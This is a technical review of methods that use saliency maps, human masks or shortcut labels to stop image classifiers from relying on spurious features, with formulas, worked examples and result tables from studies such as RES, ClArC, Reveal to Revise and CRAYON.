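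The team used more labelled data than the 100 training images, because they chose the tolerance α by accuracy on 750 validation images. The choice made little difference, though. Every value they tried, including zero, beat the classifier trained on labels alone, so the tolerance is probably not the main reason for the gains.

The results with fewer images conflict with those of the GRADIA study. In *RES*, GRADIA and HAICS lowered accuracy on the gender task with only 10 or 20 training images, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting the errors in the masks. In the earlier study, GRADIA raised the AUC with the same numbers of images. The experiments used different network sizes and measures, and results from samples this small vary a lot, so it is unclear whether a simple map loss helps or harms when images are very scarce.

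### What the theorem in *RES* covers

Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem as justification for their loss. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a network f on new images, with the prediction loss and the explanation loss added together. Let f* be the network with the lowest possible L, and f̂ the one that training produces. With high probability,

0 ≤ L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ (K₁ + K₂) × C₁‖θ*‖ / m^(r/2) + 2C₂ / √N + 2δ

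N is the number of training images, m grows with the number of parameters in the network, and δ is the gap between the final training loss and the lowest possible one. K₁ and K₂ limit how steeply the prediction loss and the explanation loss can change, θ* stands for the parameters of f*, and C₁, C₂ and r are constants for a given type of network. The bound therefore gets tighter with a larger network, more images and more thorough training.

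The explanation loss is part of L for both networks, so the theorem is not a comparison of training with and without it. Suppose one network has a prediction loss of 0.20 and an explanation loss of 0.50, for a total of 0.70. Another has losses of 0.25 and 0.10, for a total of 0.35. If 0.35 is the lowest possible total, the second network is f* and the gap in the theorem is zero, even though the second network predicts worse than the first.

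The same argument works for training on labels alone, where the explanation loss drops out, K₂ becomes zero, and the first term of the bound gets smaller. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the loss on the training images is close to the expected loss on new ones. The support for *RES* therefore comes from its experiments.

### When annotators disagree

Medical images often come with masks from several people. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans, up to four radiologists outlined each lung nodule. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes three problems with using masks like these. Annotators differ in how tightly they draw their outlines. For privacy reasons, the files often don't record who drew which mask. And not every annotator marks every image.

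A simple way to combine masks from several annotators is a consensus mask, which keeps the pixels that at least half of them marked. *MAGI* instead trains a second network to imitate each annotator, whose habits are represented by a list of numbers. The network takes these numbers, the image and the consensus mask, and predicts the mask that the annotator would draw. These predictions also fill in masks that annotators did not provide.

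To learn each annotator's habits, the program must infer who drew each unsigned mask. It pairs the real masks with the generated ones so that the total difference is as small as possible. Suppose mask X differs by 10 pixels from the mask generated for annotator 1 and by 40 from the one generated for annotator 2. For mask Y, the differences are 20 and 30. Both real masks are closer to annotator 1's generated mask, but the program assigns X to annotator 1 and Y to annotator 2, because that pairing has a total difference of 40 pixels and the opposite pairing has 60.

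The classifier then learns from all the generated masks E_u, with a weight w_u for each annotator:

explanation loss = Σ_u w_u |E_u − map|, with Σ_u w_u = 1

Training also sets each annotator's weight, which should let it discount careless annotators, but the loss measures how closely their masks match the classifier's maps, not how carefully they drew them. If one annotator's masks differ from the map by 0.3 on average and another's by 0.5, equal weights give a loss of 0.4, and putting all the weight on the first gives 0.3. Training therefore shifts weight toward annotators whose masks already match the classifier's maps, and early in training those maps may be wrong.

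Zhang and colleagues tested *MAGI* on finding lung nodules, with 100 training images, and on finding pancreatic tumours, with 40:

| Training | Lung: accuracy | Lung: AUC | Pancreas: accuracy | Pancreas: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 66.4% | 0.718 | 85.1% | 0.961 |
| Consensus mask | 67.4% | 0.723 | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| RES-G | 68.6% | 0.747 | 89.9% | 0.967 |
| *MAGI* | 69.0% | 0.742 | 90.0% | 0.969 |

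*MAGI* improved on the plain consensus mask but scored about the same as RES-G, which had the higher AUC on the lung scans. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so these small differences don't show which method is better. Its results table also lists the same five pancreas scores, to three decimal places, for HAICS and for training on one randomly chosen mask per image, which looks like a copying error.

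The disagreement in these tests was partly artificial, because the team added noise by randomly moving the outlines inwards or outwards. Compared with the reference outlines, the consensus of the generated masks had about a quarter less squared error than the consensus of the noisy masks on the lung scans, and a third less on the pancreas scans. Real experts can also disagree about whether a spot is a nodule at all, and moving the outlines doesn't test that.

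### Which loss, layer and map to use

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared these choices on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Most of the photographs show several kinds of object, and the masks were boxes around the objects instead of careful outlines. The team compared four losses. In the formulas, A is the map's score at a pixel, rescaled so that the highest is 1, and B is 1 inside the box and 0 outside:

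| Loss | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | average of \|B − A\| | GRADIA and *RES* |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ B log A / Σ B | HAICS |
| RRR* | Σ (1 − B) A² | RRR, extended to any map |
| Energy | −Σ BA / Σ A | new |

The energy loss is the share of the map's saliency that falls inside the box, with a minus sign so that training increases it.

A box usually contains some background, and the losses treat it differently. Take a box of four cells in which the object fills two. One map has scores of 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, and another has scores of 1 in all four cells. The energy loss and RRR* rate the two maps equally, because neither has any saliency outside the box. L1 and cross-entropy both prefer the second map, so they teach the classifier to spread its saliency over the background in the box. This version of cross-entropy also ignores everything outside the box, so a map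 with scores of 1 across the whole image would get a perfect loss. (*RES* describes the HAICS loss as using irrelevant regions as well, which would prevent this.)

Better maps often came with some loss of accuracy, so Rao and colleagues trained each combination at three strengths of guidance and compared the versions that no other version beat on every measure. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the share of saliency inside the boxes, and L1 usually gave the best trade-off between accuracy and IoU. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results alone are not a reason to prefer either.

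A better reason comes from a part of the PASCAL VOC test set that has exact object outlines. Models trained with the energy loss placed a larger share of the saliency inside the boxes on the object itself than models trained with L1 did, although both losses used only boxes during training.

The best layer for the map depended on the type of network. In an ordinary ResNet-50, pixel-level maps were noisy, and guidance improved them only a little. Guidance worked much better for B-cos networks, which compute their output as a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weighted pixels can serve as the map. With the energy loss, a B-cos network put 71.7% of its saliency inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. The ordinary network reached at most 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. At the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, guidance improved the maps of every type of network.

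Guiding an earlier layer takes longer because the backward pass goes through more of the network. Rao and colleagues found that, for B-cos networks, guiding a middle layer improved the pixel-level maps about as much and made training 1.7 times as fast.

Overall, networks with better-placed maps tended to be less accurate, but some guided networks became more accurate. In one case the share of saliency inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points and the F1 score by 1.4. Rao and colleagues explain that guidance makes the network rely less on the surroundings, which are still useful clues because the test photographs resemble the training ones.

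Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) saw no such loss of accuracy in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, where they trained LRP maps to trace the outlines of objects. In their version of LRP, a map's scores add up to approximately the class score. If an image contains no cat, pushing the "cat" map down everywhere therefore also lowers the "cat" score, which reduces the classification loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that accuracy held up because the map loss and the classification loss agree in this way. They also trained the maps for all classes at once, whereas Rao and colleagues picked one class per image at random. Because the two studies differ in several such ways, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

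### Fewer and rougher annotations

A common objection to these methods is that masks take a lot of work to draw. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues that this limits the size of the datasets on which developers can use the methods. Boxes take much less work to draw than outlines, and Rao and colleagues also tested how many boxes guidance requires.

With boxes on 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images, or 25 photographs, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, and the F1 score fell by only 0.3. The IoU rose by only 1.4 points, and that gain came with a 2.5-point drop in F1. So boxes on 25 photographs were enough to shift the saliency towards the objects, but not to make the maps match the size of the boxes. Boxes on 10% of the images gave nearly the same results as boxes on all of them.

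The energy loss also worked with rough boxes. When the team enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50%, networks trained with the energy loss did almost as well as before, while those trained with L1 got steadily worse. L1 rewards a map for filling the box, so a bigger box trains the network to include more background in its map.

These tests measure the maps. To see whether guidance also helps against a shortcut, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training images every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but in the test images the birds appear equally often on both. Only 1% of the training images had boxes. The team chose the final version of each network using validation images with the same shortcut, so the choice did not benefit from any knowledge of the shifted test set. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over four runs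 for the guided networks and two for the others:

| Network and training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, labels only | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, energy loss on the pixels | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, labels only | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, energy loss on the pixels | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, energy loss at the last layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

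In the main text of the paper, the B-cos network's "worst-group" accuracy rises from 43.4% to 56.1%. That group is waterbirds on land. The network did worse on landbirds on water both before and after retraining, and its accuracy there rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the background was still misleading the network on most of those pictures.

B-cos networks had better maps on the everyday photographs, but the ordinary network improved much more with guidance at its last layer. Guiding the ordinary network's pixel-level maps made it worse at recognising waterbirds on land. A developer who chose the network and layer by map quality could therefore miss the combination that best reduces reliance on the shortcut.

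### A separate map for each abnormality

A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places. If the explanation loss merges all the boxes into one mask, it can reward the wrong evidence. For example, in an X-ray with an enlarged heart and a small lung nodule, the loss would not penalize the map for "nodule" for marking the heart.

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) avoid this by computing a Grad-CAM map for each abnormality in the image and comparing it only with the boxes for that abnormality. They use one classifier for all 14 abnormalities. The problem didn't arise in their previous paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), because they trained a separate classifier for each abnormality.

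The program rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the scores of at least 0.5. The penalty for one abnormality in one image is

penalty = 1 − (kept saliency inside its boxes / all kept saliency)

Like the energy loss, this trains the classifier to keep its map inside the boxes but does not require the map to fill them. A rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and Faruqui and Dubey did not want to teach the classifier to use it.

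The program then averages the penalties within each abnormality, and then across abnormalities, so that common abnormalities don't dominate. Suppose a batch has eight images of an enlarged heart with a penalty of 0.2 each and two images of a nodule with a penalty of 0.7 each. A plain average over the ten images would be 0.30. Averaging by abnormality first gives (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45, because the nodule maps get more weight.

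They tested the method on 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a collection in which radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities. One of the four networks was convolutional (EfficientNet-B1), and the other three were transformers. The table compares training on labels alone with the strongest guidance. Mean average precision is the average precision for each abnormality, averaged over all 14:

| Network | Share of saliency in the right boxes | Mean average precision |
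|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

Even the weakest guidance, with a tenth of the weight, raised the share to between 0.42 and 0.55. Predictions improved for three of the four networks and got slightly worse for ViT-B/32. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The share for ViT-B/32 was 0.422 with the weakest guidance, rose to 0.552 at an intermediate strength and fell to 0.403 with the strongest, which suggests results vary a good deal between runs.

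The method worked less well for small findings. Some boxes, such as those for scarring or thickening of the lung's lining, were far smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, so a map could highlight nearly the right place and still score near zero. In some Swin-B maps for enlarged hearts, saliency also spread onto the black padding around the X-ray, which cannot contain evidence of disease.

Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the results, so they accept that better scores don't show that the maps are faithful or that other saliency methods would agree. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, for example, a Grad-CAM penalty improved the Grad-CAM maps far more than the LIME maps. For the transformers, Faruqui and Dubey's program avoided calculating a gradient of a gradient by treating Grad-CAM's feature-map weights as fixed numbers when it adjusted the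 network.

The experiments vary the strength of guidance but never merge the boxes into one mask. They show that guidance moves the maps into the right boxes, but not how much of the improvement comes from keeping the boxes separate. Training the same networks with merged boxes and scoring them on X-rays with two or more abnormalities would measure that.

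## Correcting the model through its training images or internal features

A developer who has found a shortcut with a saliency map can correct the model without training the map itself. The developer can alter the part of the training images that the model shouldn't rely on, or remove its trace from the network's internal features. Most of these corrections don't require a differentiable map, so they also work with LIME maps.

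### Altered copies of the training images

The interactive loop and counterexamples that Schramowski and colleagues describe build on CAIPI, an earlier method from Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). CAIPI shows a person a LIME explanation, and the person marks the irrelevant parts of the image. Each counterexample is a copy of the image that keeps the same label and changes only one of those parts.

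The program can fill the marked part with random values, a different fixed value, or values from other training images of the same class. The last option works poorly against many shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, for example, every 7 has a square of the same shade of grey, so copying the square from another 7 would leave the shortcut intact. Teso and Kersting used random values on decoy Fashion MNIST, and the copies greatly raised accuracy.

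They explain the effect with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The examples that shape the classifier score exactly 1. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₂ is irrelevant, and two copies of an image have the values (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.9). If both score exactly 1, then

w₁ + 0.2w₂ + b = 1 and w₁ + 0.9w₂ + b = 1

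Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.7w₂ = 0, so the classifier has to ignore x₂.

The copies have less effect on a classifier that can fit them in some other way. Teso and Kersting also used the tiny coloured images from the RRR experiments, in which either the corners or three pixels at the top identify the class. An SVM that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed in response to the corrections, while one that favours a few features moved towards the rule that the corrections supported. In these tests, a program replaced the human annotator and marked every irrelevant part. Real annotators will miss some, and Friedrich and colleagues found that counterexamples altering only half of the decoy square lost most of their benefit.

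### Matching activations with and without the background

ActDiff, from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also makes an altered copy, but it compares what happens inside the network. A human mask x_seg is 1 in the relevant region and 0 elsewhere. The program keeps the relevant region and shuffles the remaining pixels:

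x_masked = x × x_seg + shuffle(x) × (1 − x_seg)

It then penalises the distance between the network's activations on the two versions:

L = cross-entropy + λ ‖o_l(x_masked) − o_l(x)‖₂

Here o_l is the output of layer l before any ReLU. If a two-neuron layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) for the full image and (2.0, 0.2) for the masked one, the distance is 0.8. Training can lower this distance by making the second neuron respond less to the background.

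The program reshuffles the background pixels each time, so the network cannot learn a fixed pattern. Shuffling also avoids adding blank patches, which would look unlike the training images. But it preserves the background's average brightness and colour, and a network could still use either as a shortcut without penalty.

Viviano and colleagues tested ActDiff on 500 artificial images that contained one or two crosses. A small box sat in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. When they swapped the corners, an ordinary network's AUC fell to zero because it had learned only the box. A network trained with ActDiff learned to use the crosses. RRR and GradMask also kept the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best performance. The team used validation images with the corners already swapped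 to decide when to stop training, but a developer would rarely have such images. On real X-rays, networks with better maps did not always predict better.

### Stable predictions when irrelevant pixels change

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, train the network to keep its prediction under the worst change to the irrelevant pixels:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε × m), y)

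The mask m is 1 at the irrelevant pixels, ℓ is the cross-entropy, and κ limits how far each pixel can change. One version averages the loss over random changes, much as CAIPI does. Another searches step by step for the change that increases the loss most. A third calculates a bound on that increase, which is practical only for small networks.

Their case for this approach is the weakness that Ghitu and colleagues later tried to fix with R4: a gradient penalty controls the network only at the training images. Suppose x₂ is 1 when a hospital tag is present and 0 when it is absent, and the network's output includes the term

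g(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³, with slope 6x₂ − 6x₂²

The slope of g is zero at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so a gradient penalty on x₂ is zero for every training image, even though removing the tag lowers g from 1 to 0. A loss that measures the effect of changing x₂ by as much as 1 would detect this. Heo and colleagues saw the same problem in a small network with two inputs. The network's decision boundary ran in the right direction at each training point but curved between them.

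The gradient penalty can still work if the function is smooth enough, because a nearly straight line can't be flat at both ends and rise in the middle. Developers can make a network smoother with stronger weight decay, but that also limits how it uses the relevant pixels. Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of smooth functions. Their lower bound on the irrelevant feature's effect under gradient constraints shrinks only as the whole function gets smoother. Their upper bound on the effect under perturbations also shrinks as training covers more of the feature's possible values. The theorems don't cover neural networks, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

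Perturbation training works less well when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model in which D irrelevant features each predict the label perfectly, while the one relevant feature has noise with variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.09 with a hundred.

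The table gives the accuracy for the group of images that each network handled worst:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst change found by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and RRR together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

In this version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the image, a situation that the linear model predicts will cause problems. RRR weakened the network's response to both the decoy and the digit. The perturbation loss preserved the response to the digit but did not fully remove the response to the decoy, so the two losses complemented each other.

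Compared with training on labels only, the combined loss raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. RRR alone lowered it to 63.2%. The worst group improved partly through a trade-off in which the network raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. Few clinics would accept this without changing the cut-off for a diagnosis.

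### Finding the shortcut's direction and removing it

All the methods so far need someone to mark pixels. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, needs only images labelled by whether they contain the shortcut. The labels can come from SpRAy's groups of similar maps.

1. Collect images of one class, some with the shortcut and some without. Using a single class keeps the difference between classes out of the comparison.
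2. Record the network's activations for these images at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector v that points in the direction of the shortcut.
4. Use v to correct the network.

The simplest correction, P-ClArC, inserts a projection after the chosen layer:

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is an image's activation vector and z is the average activation vector for images without the shortcut. The projection moves every image to the same position along v and leaves all other directions unchanged. It requires no retraining.

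Take a layer with two neurons, one that responds to coloured patches and one that responds to signs of malignancy. The average for benign images without a patch is z = (1, 2). If v is (1, 0), an image with activations (5, 2) becomes (1, 2), as if the patch had never been there. If the estimate of v is off, at (0.8, 0.6), then v·a = 5.2 and v·z = 2, so the projection subtracts 3.2v = (2.56, 1.92):

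| Image | Before | With v = (1, 0) | With v = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.44, 0.08) |
| Malignant, without a patch | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (−0.92, 4.56) |

Projecting out the faulty direction v removes only part of the patch and also weakens the sign of malignancy in an image without a patch. P-ClArC applies the same projection to every image, so an error in v affects all of them.

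A-ClArC goes the other way. During retraining it pushes the activations of randomly chosen images of every class towards the shortcut, which then no longer distinguishes the classes. The program retrains only the layers above v, since changing the earlier ones could shift the shortcut to a different direction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a later variant, RR-ClArC, that carries the RRR idea over to internal features. It penalises

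(∂S/∂a · v)²

where S is a class score, or a weighted sum of class scores. The developer can switch the penalty off for classes in which the feature is good evidence, which a projection can't do.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a network trained on skin lesions in which coloured plasters appeared only beside benign moles. Adding v to the activations at a middle layer cut the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96. This recovery does not by itself show that v represents plasters, because P-ClArC removes whatever lies along v and would undo the addition in any case. At the input layer, adding v lowered the probability of "mole" as well, so v was meaningless there, yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues therefore also checked v by mapping which pixels its linear classifier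 used, and at a late layer the map marked the plasters precisely.

### When the direction carries useful information

The best layer for removing a shortcut depends on the shortcut. In ImageNet, Anders and colleagues removed simple features such as a border more precisely at early layers, and complex ones such as a mannequin's head at later layers. The method failed to remove rounded image corners as a shortcut for the "stole" class because every stole picture with such corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. At the later layer, the projection mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

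Something similar happened with a classifier that labelled faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Women with collars were rare in the data, so the team computed v from pictures of men. The resulting v reflected visible ears as well as collars, and in pictures of women the projection often acted on the eyes and hairline instead. P-ClArC corrected a larger percentage of the classifier's wrong answers than the percentage of right answers it spoiled. But the classifier had been 94% accurate, so the spoiled answers outnumbered the corrected ones and overall accuracy fell.

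A linear classifier trained to find a shortcut can itself learn a shortcut. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such classifiers often separate images with and without a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. High accuracy in step 3 is therefore no guarantee that v is right. Delzer and Bender prefer a different estimate,

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where q is 1 for images with the shortcut and 0 for the others. This equals the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it. It is less sensitive to noise, but it would still include the blue stole, because the stole is part of the difference between the two averages.

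*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions of different concepts to be at right angles before the projection. In a test with an artificial shortcut, P-ClArC with the original direction did slightly better on images containing the shortcut but lost a lot of accuracy on clean ones. With the adjusted direction, it did well on both. The adjustment requires labels for the other concepts too, so it can protect only the useful features that someone has labeled.

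*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which the projection failed badly. P-ClArC brought accuracy to 16.9% on clean images and 17.1% on images with the shortcut. A small gap between the two test sets, here 0.23 points, doesn't mean the correction worked if the network fails on both. The paper promotes a rival method, which edits the network using a few cleaned images, so its settings may not have favoured P-ClArC.

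### Reveal to Revise

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine the search for shortcuts, the correction and the test in a cycle:

1. Find a suspicious feature, either with SpRAy or by looking at the image regions that matter most to each internal feature.
2. Label the images that contain it, compute v, and map which pixels drive v's linear classifier. A cut-off turns this map into a mask.
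3. Correct the network with RRR, CDEP or ClArC.
4. Cut the feature out with the mask, paste it into other test images, and measure both the accuracy and the share of the saliency that falls on it. Repeat the cycle if another shortcut remains.

The second step produces masks without manual drawing, but this means a wrong v could spoil both the correction and the test.

Both ways of searching proved necessary. Inspecting the internal features revealed a problem that SpRAy did not: networks estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays were using the size of a lead letter "L" that marks the side of the body. The dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand.

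To compare corrections, Pahde and colleagues added a line of text to some training images of one class of skin lesion and retrained only the last layers of each network. They then added the text to every test image:

| Correction | ResNet-18: saliency on the text | ResNet-18: accuracy | EfficientNet-B0: saliency on the text | EfficientNet-B0: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 63.9% | 30.2% |
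| RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% | 24.6% | 65.9% |
| CDEP | 22.2% | 59.4% | not tested | not tested |
| P-ClArC | 33.6% | 34.4% | 62.5% | 29.8% |
| A-ClArC | 38.4% | 45.3% | 65.6% | 79.4% |

RRR was the most consistent, though it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the original test images from 89.5% to 84.8%. P-ClArC had almost no effect. A-ClArC gave EfficientNet-B0 the highest accuracy of all but slightly increased the saliency on the text, so a developer judging it by the saliency map would have rejected the correction that worked best. Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC leads the network to develop other strategies without directly penalising its use of the text. On a third network, VGG-16, only RRR helped much, and accuracy still reached only 32.4%, probably because the last layers alone had too little useful information.

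The team also ran the cycle three times on VGG-16 to correct for skin markings, plasters and rulers, keeping the earlier penalties each time. The share of saliency on plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%. Accuracy on images with these features pasted in rose by only 0.6 to 3.1 points.

A successor, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), reduces the amount of labelling needed. Its method starts from a few images known to contain the shortcut, computes v, and uses v to score the images labelled as clean. High scores point to shortcut images that the first search missed. After correcting the labels, the method computes v again and uses the result to locate the shortcut.

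### Yes-or-no judgements

CRAYON, which Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) present in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, asks people for neither masks nor shortcut labels. One version does train the map, using the classifier's own original map as the target. People see the Grad-CAM map for a training image and answer a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" With M for the original map and M′ for the map during retraining, both scaled to a maximum of 1, the added losses are

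Σ M′(1 − M) if the answer is yes, and Σ M′M if it is no

A yes trains the network to keep its saliency where it was, and a no trains it to move the saliency elsewhere. If the original map M is (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the answer is no, the loss is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for an unchanged map and 0 for a map confined to the last two cells. The loss doesn't measure whether those cells are any better.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the yes answers. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group was 72.3% with both losses, 67.4% with the yes loss alone and 46.6% with the no loss alone. This suggests that the method would help less with a classifier that almost never uses the right part of the image, because there would be few yes answers to learn from.

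The other version of CRAYON works on internal features. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, people see the three image patches that activate it most and judge whether the patches show relevant evidence. The program removes the neurons that most of these people judge irrelevant, then retrains the last layer. On Waterbirds, it removed 1,034 of the 2,048 neurons.

Lee and colleagues collected judgements from 5,893 people and compared CRAYON with 12 other methods. Besides Waterbirds, they used face photographs (CelebA) in which most people with black hair smile and most with blond hair don't, and ImageNet pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first two and ordinary accuracy for the third:

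| Method | Waterbirds | Smiles | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28.4% | 32.6% | 78.3% |
| RRR | 54.0% | 42.2% | 80.1% |
| GRADIA | 60.9% | 41.8% | 79.8% |
| ActDiff | 64.6% | 41.3% | 75.8% |
| Boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| CRAYON, maps | 72.3% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, neurons | 69.0% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| CRAYON, both | 76.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |

These tests use images where the shortcut fails, so they measure the classifier and not just its map. The huge lead on smiles calls for some caution, though. CelebA has no masks, so the team generated them for the rival methods from the usual positions of the eyes and mouth. Those masks excluded the cheeks, which also change when a person smiles. CRAYON's annotators instead saw the highlighted part of the face and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling, which is a better test than whether the highlight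 fell inside a fixed region.

Removing neurons barely helped with the swapped backgrounds, where there are nine classes. Lee and colleagues point out that a feature irrelevant to one class can be relevant to another. P-ClArC has the same difficulty with its single projection.

With judgements for only 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, worst-group accuracy was 69.7%, close to the result with judgements for all of them. Reusing the judged maps to retrain ConvNeXt, a newer type of network, raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.2% to 76.7%.

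### Masks, labels and retraining

The methods differ most in what they ask of people and how much of the network they retrain:

| Method | What people provide | What the program retrains |
|---|---|---|
| CAIPI | Marks on irrelevant parts | The whole classifier |
| ActDiff | Masks of the relevant region | The whole network |
| Perturbation training | Masks of the irrelevant pixels | The whole network |
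| P-ClArC | Images labelled with or without the shortcut | Nothing |
| A-ClArC | The same labels | The layers above v |
| CRAYON, maps | A yes or no for each image | The whole network, briefly |
| CRAYON, neurons | A yes or no for each patch | The last layer |

Computing time rarely limits the lighter methods. On one graphics processor, CRAYON took 288 seconds to correct the Waterbirds classifier through its saliency maps and 111 seconds through its neurons. Lee and colleagues also tried RES, which learns from full masks, but stopped when it had not finished one training step after three hours.

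The shortcut labels are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. Delzer and Bender compared several corrections on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between shortcut and class. Those images are also needed for corrections such as deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. The rarest combination therefore limits the size of that training set.

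The most consistent method in their comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), requires no shortcut labels. An image generator changes each training image slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a person judges whether the class has really changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the program adds the new image to the training set with the original label. CFKD resembles CAIPI, except that the generator finds the part to alter. It can work even if every training image of a class has the shortcut, but it depends on a good generator, and the number of images to judge grows quickly with the number of classes. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be welcome.

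Every correction has settings that the developer chooses using validation images, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer for v. Delzer and Bender found that these settings are hard to choose reliably when only a few of those images lack the usual shortcut, a problem that better labels alone would not solve. With so few images, a few lucky predictions can decide which version of the network looks best.

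## Training for more faithful maps without human annotation

The corrections so far are for classifiers that rely on the wrong features. A sound classifier can also have noisy or misleading maps, and developers can retrain or rebuild it to improve them. The four methods in this section do this without human masks. Three take their training signal from a network's own gradients, predictions or maps, and the fourth changes the network's arithmetic so that the map is part of the calculation.

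### Saliency guided training

Input gradients can change sharply when the image changes slightly, which speckles the map with high scores on pixels that hardly matter. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, reason that irrelevant pixels should have gradients close to zero if a gradient map is faithful. They add a term to the loss that pushes the network in this direction:

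L = cross-entropy + λ D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

Here x̃ is a copy of image x with its lowest-ranked pixels replaced, and f gives the class probabilities. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c)

For each batch of images, the program takes these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.
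2. Rank the pixels by gradient.
3. Replace the k lowest-ranked pixels with random values from the same colour channel's range.
4. Run the network on both versions and compute L.
5. Adjust the weights to lower L.

Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The divergence is 0.23 if replacing the pixels changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, but only 0.002 if it changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. The program uses the gradient only to choose pixels, so it does not need to compute the gradient of a gradient, as RRR does.

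The paper's formula for step 2 sorts gradients by signed value, so strongly negative ones would be replaced first. Elsewhere the paper treats such gradients as informative, so ranking by absolute value fits its aim better.

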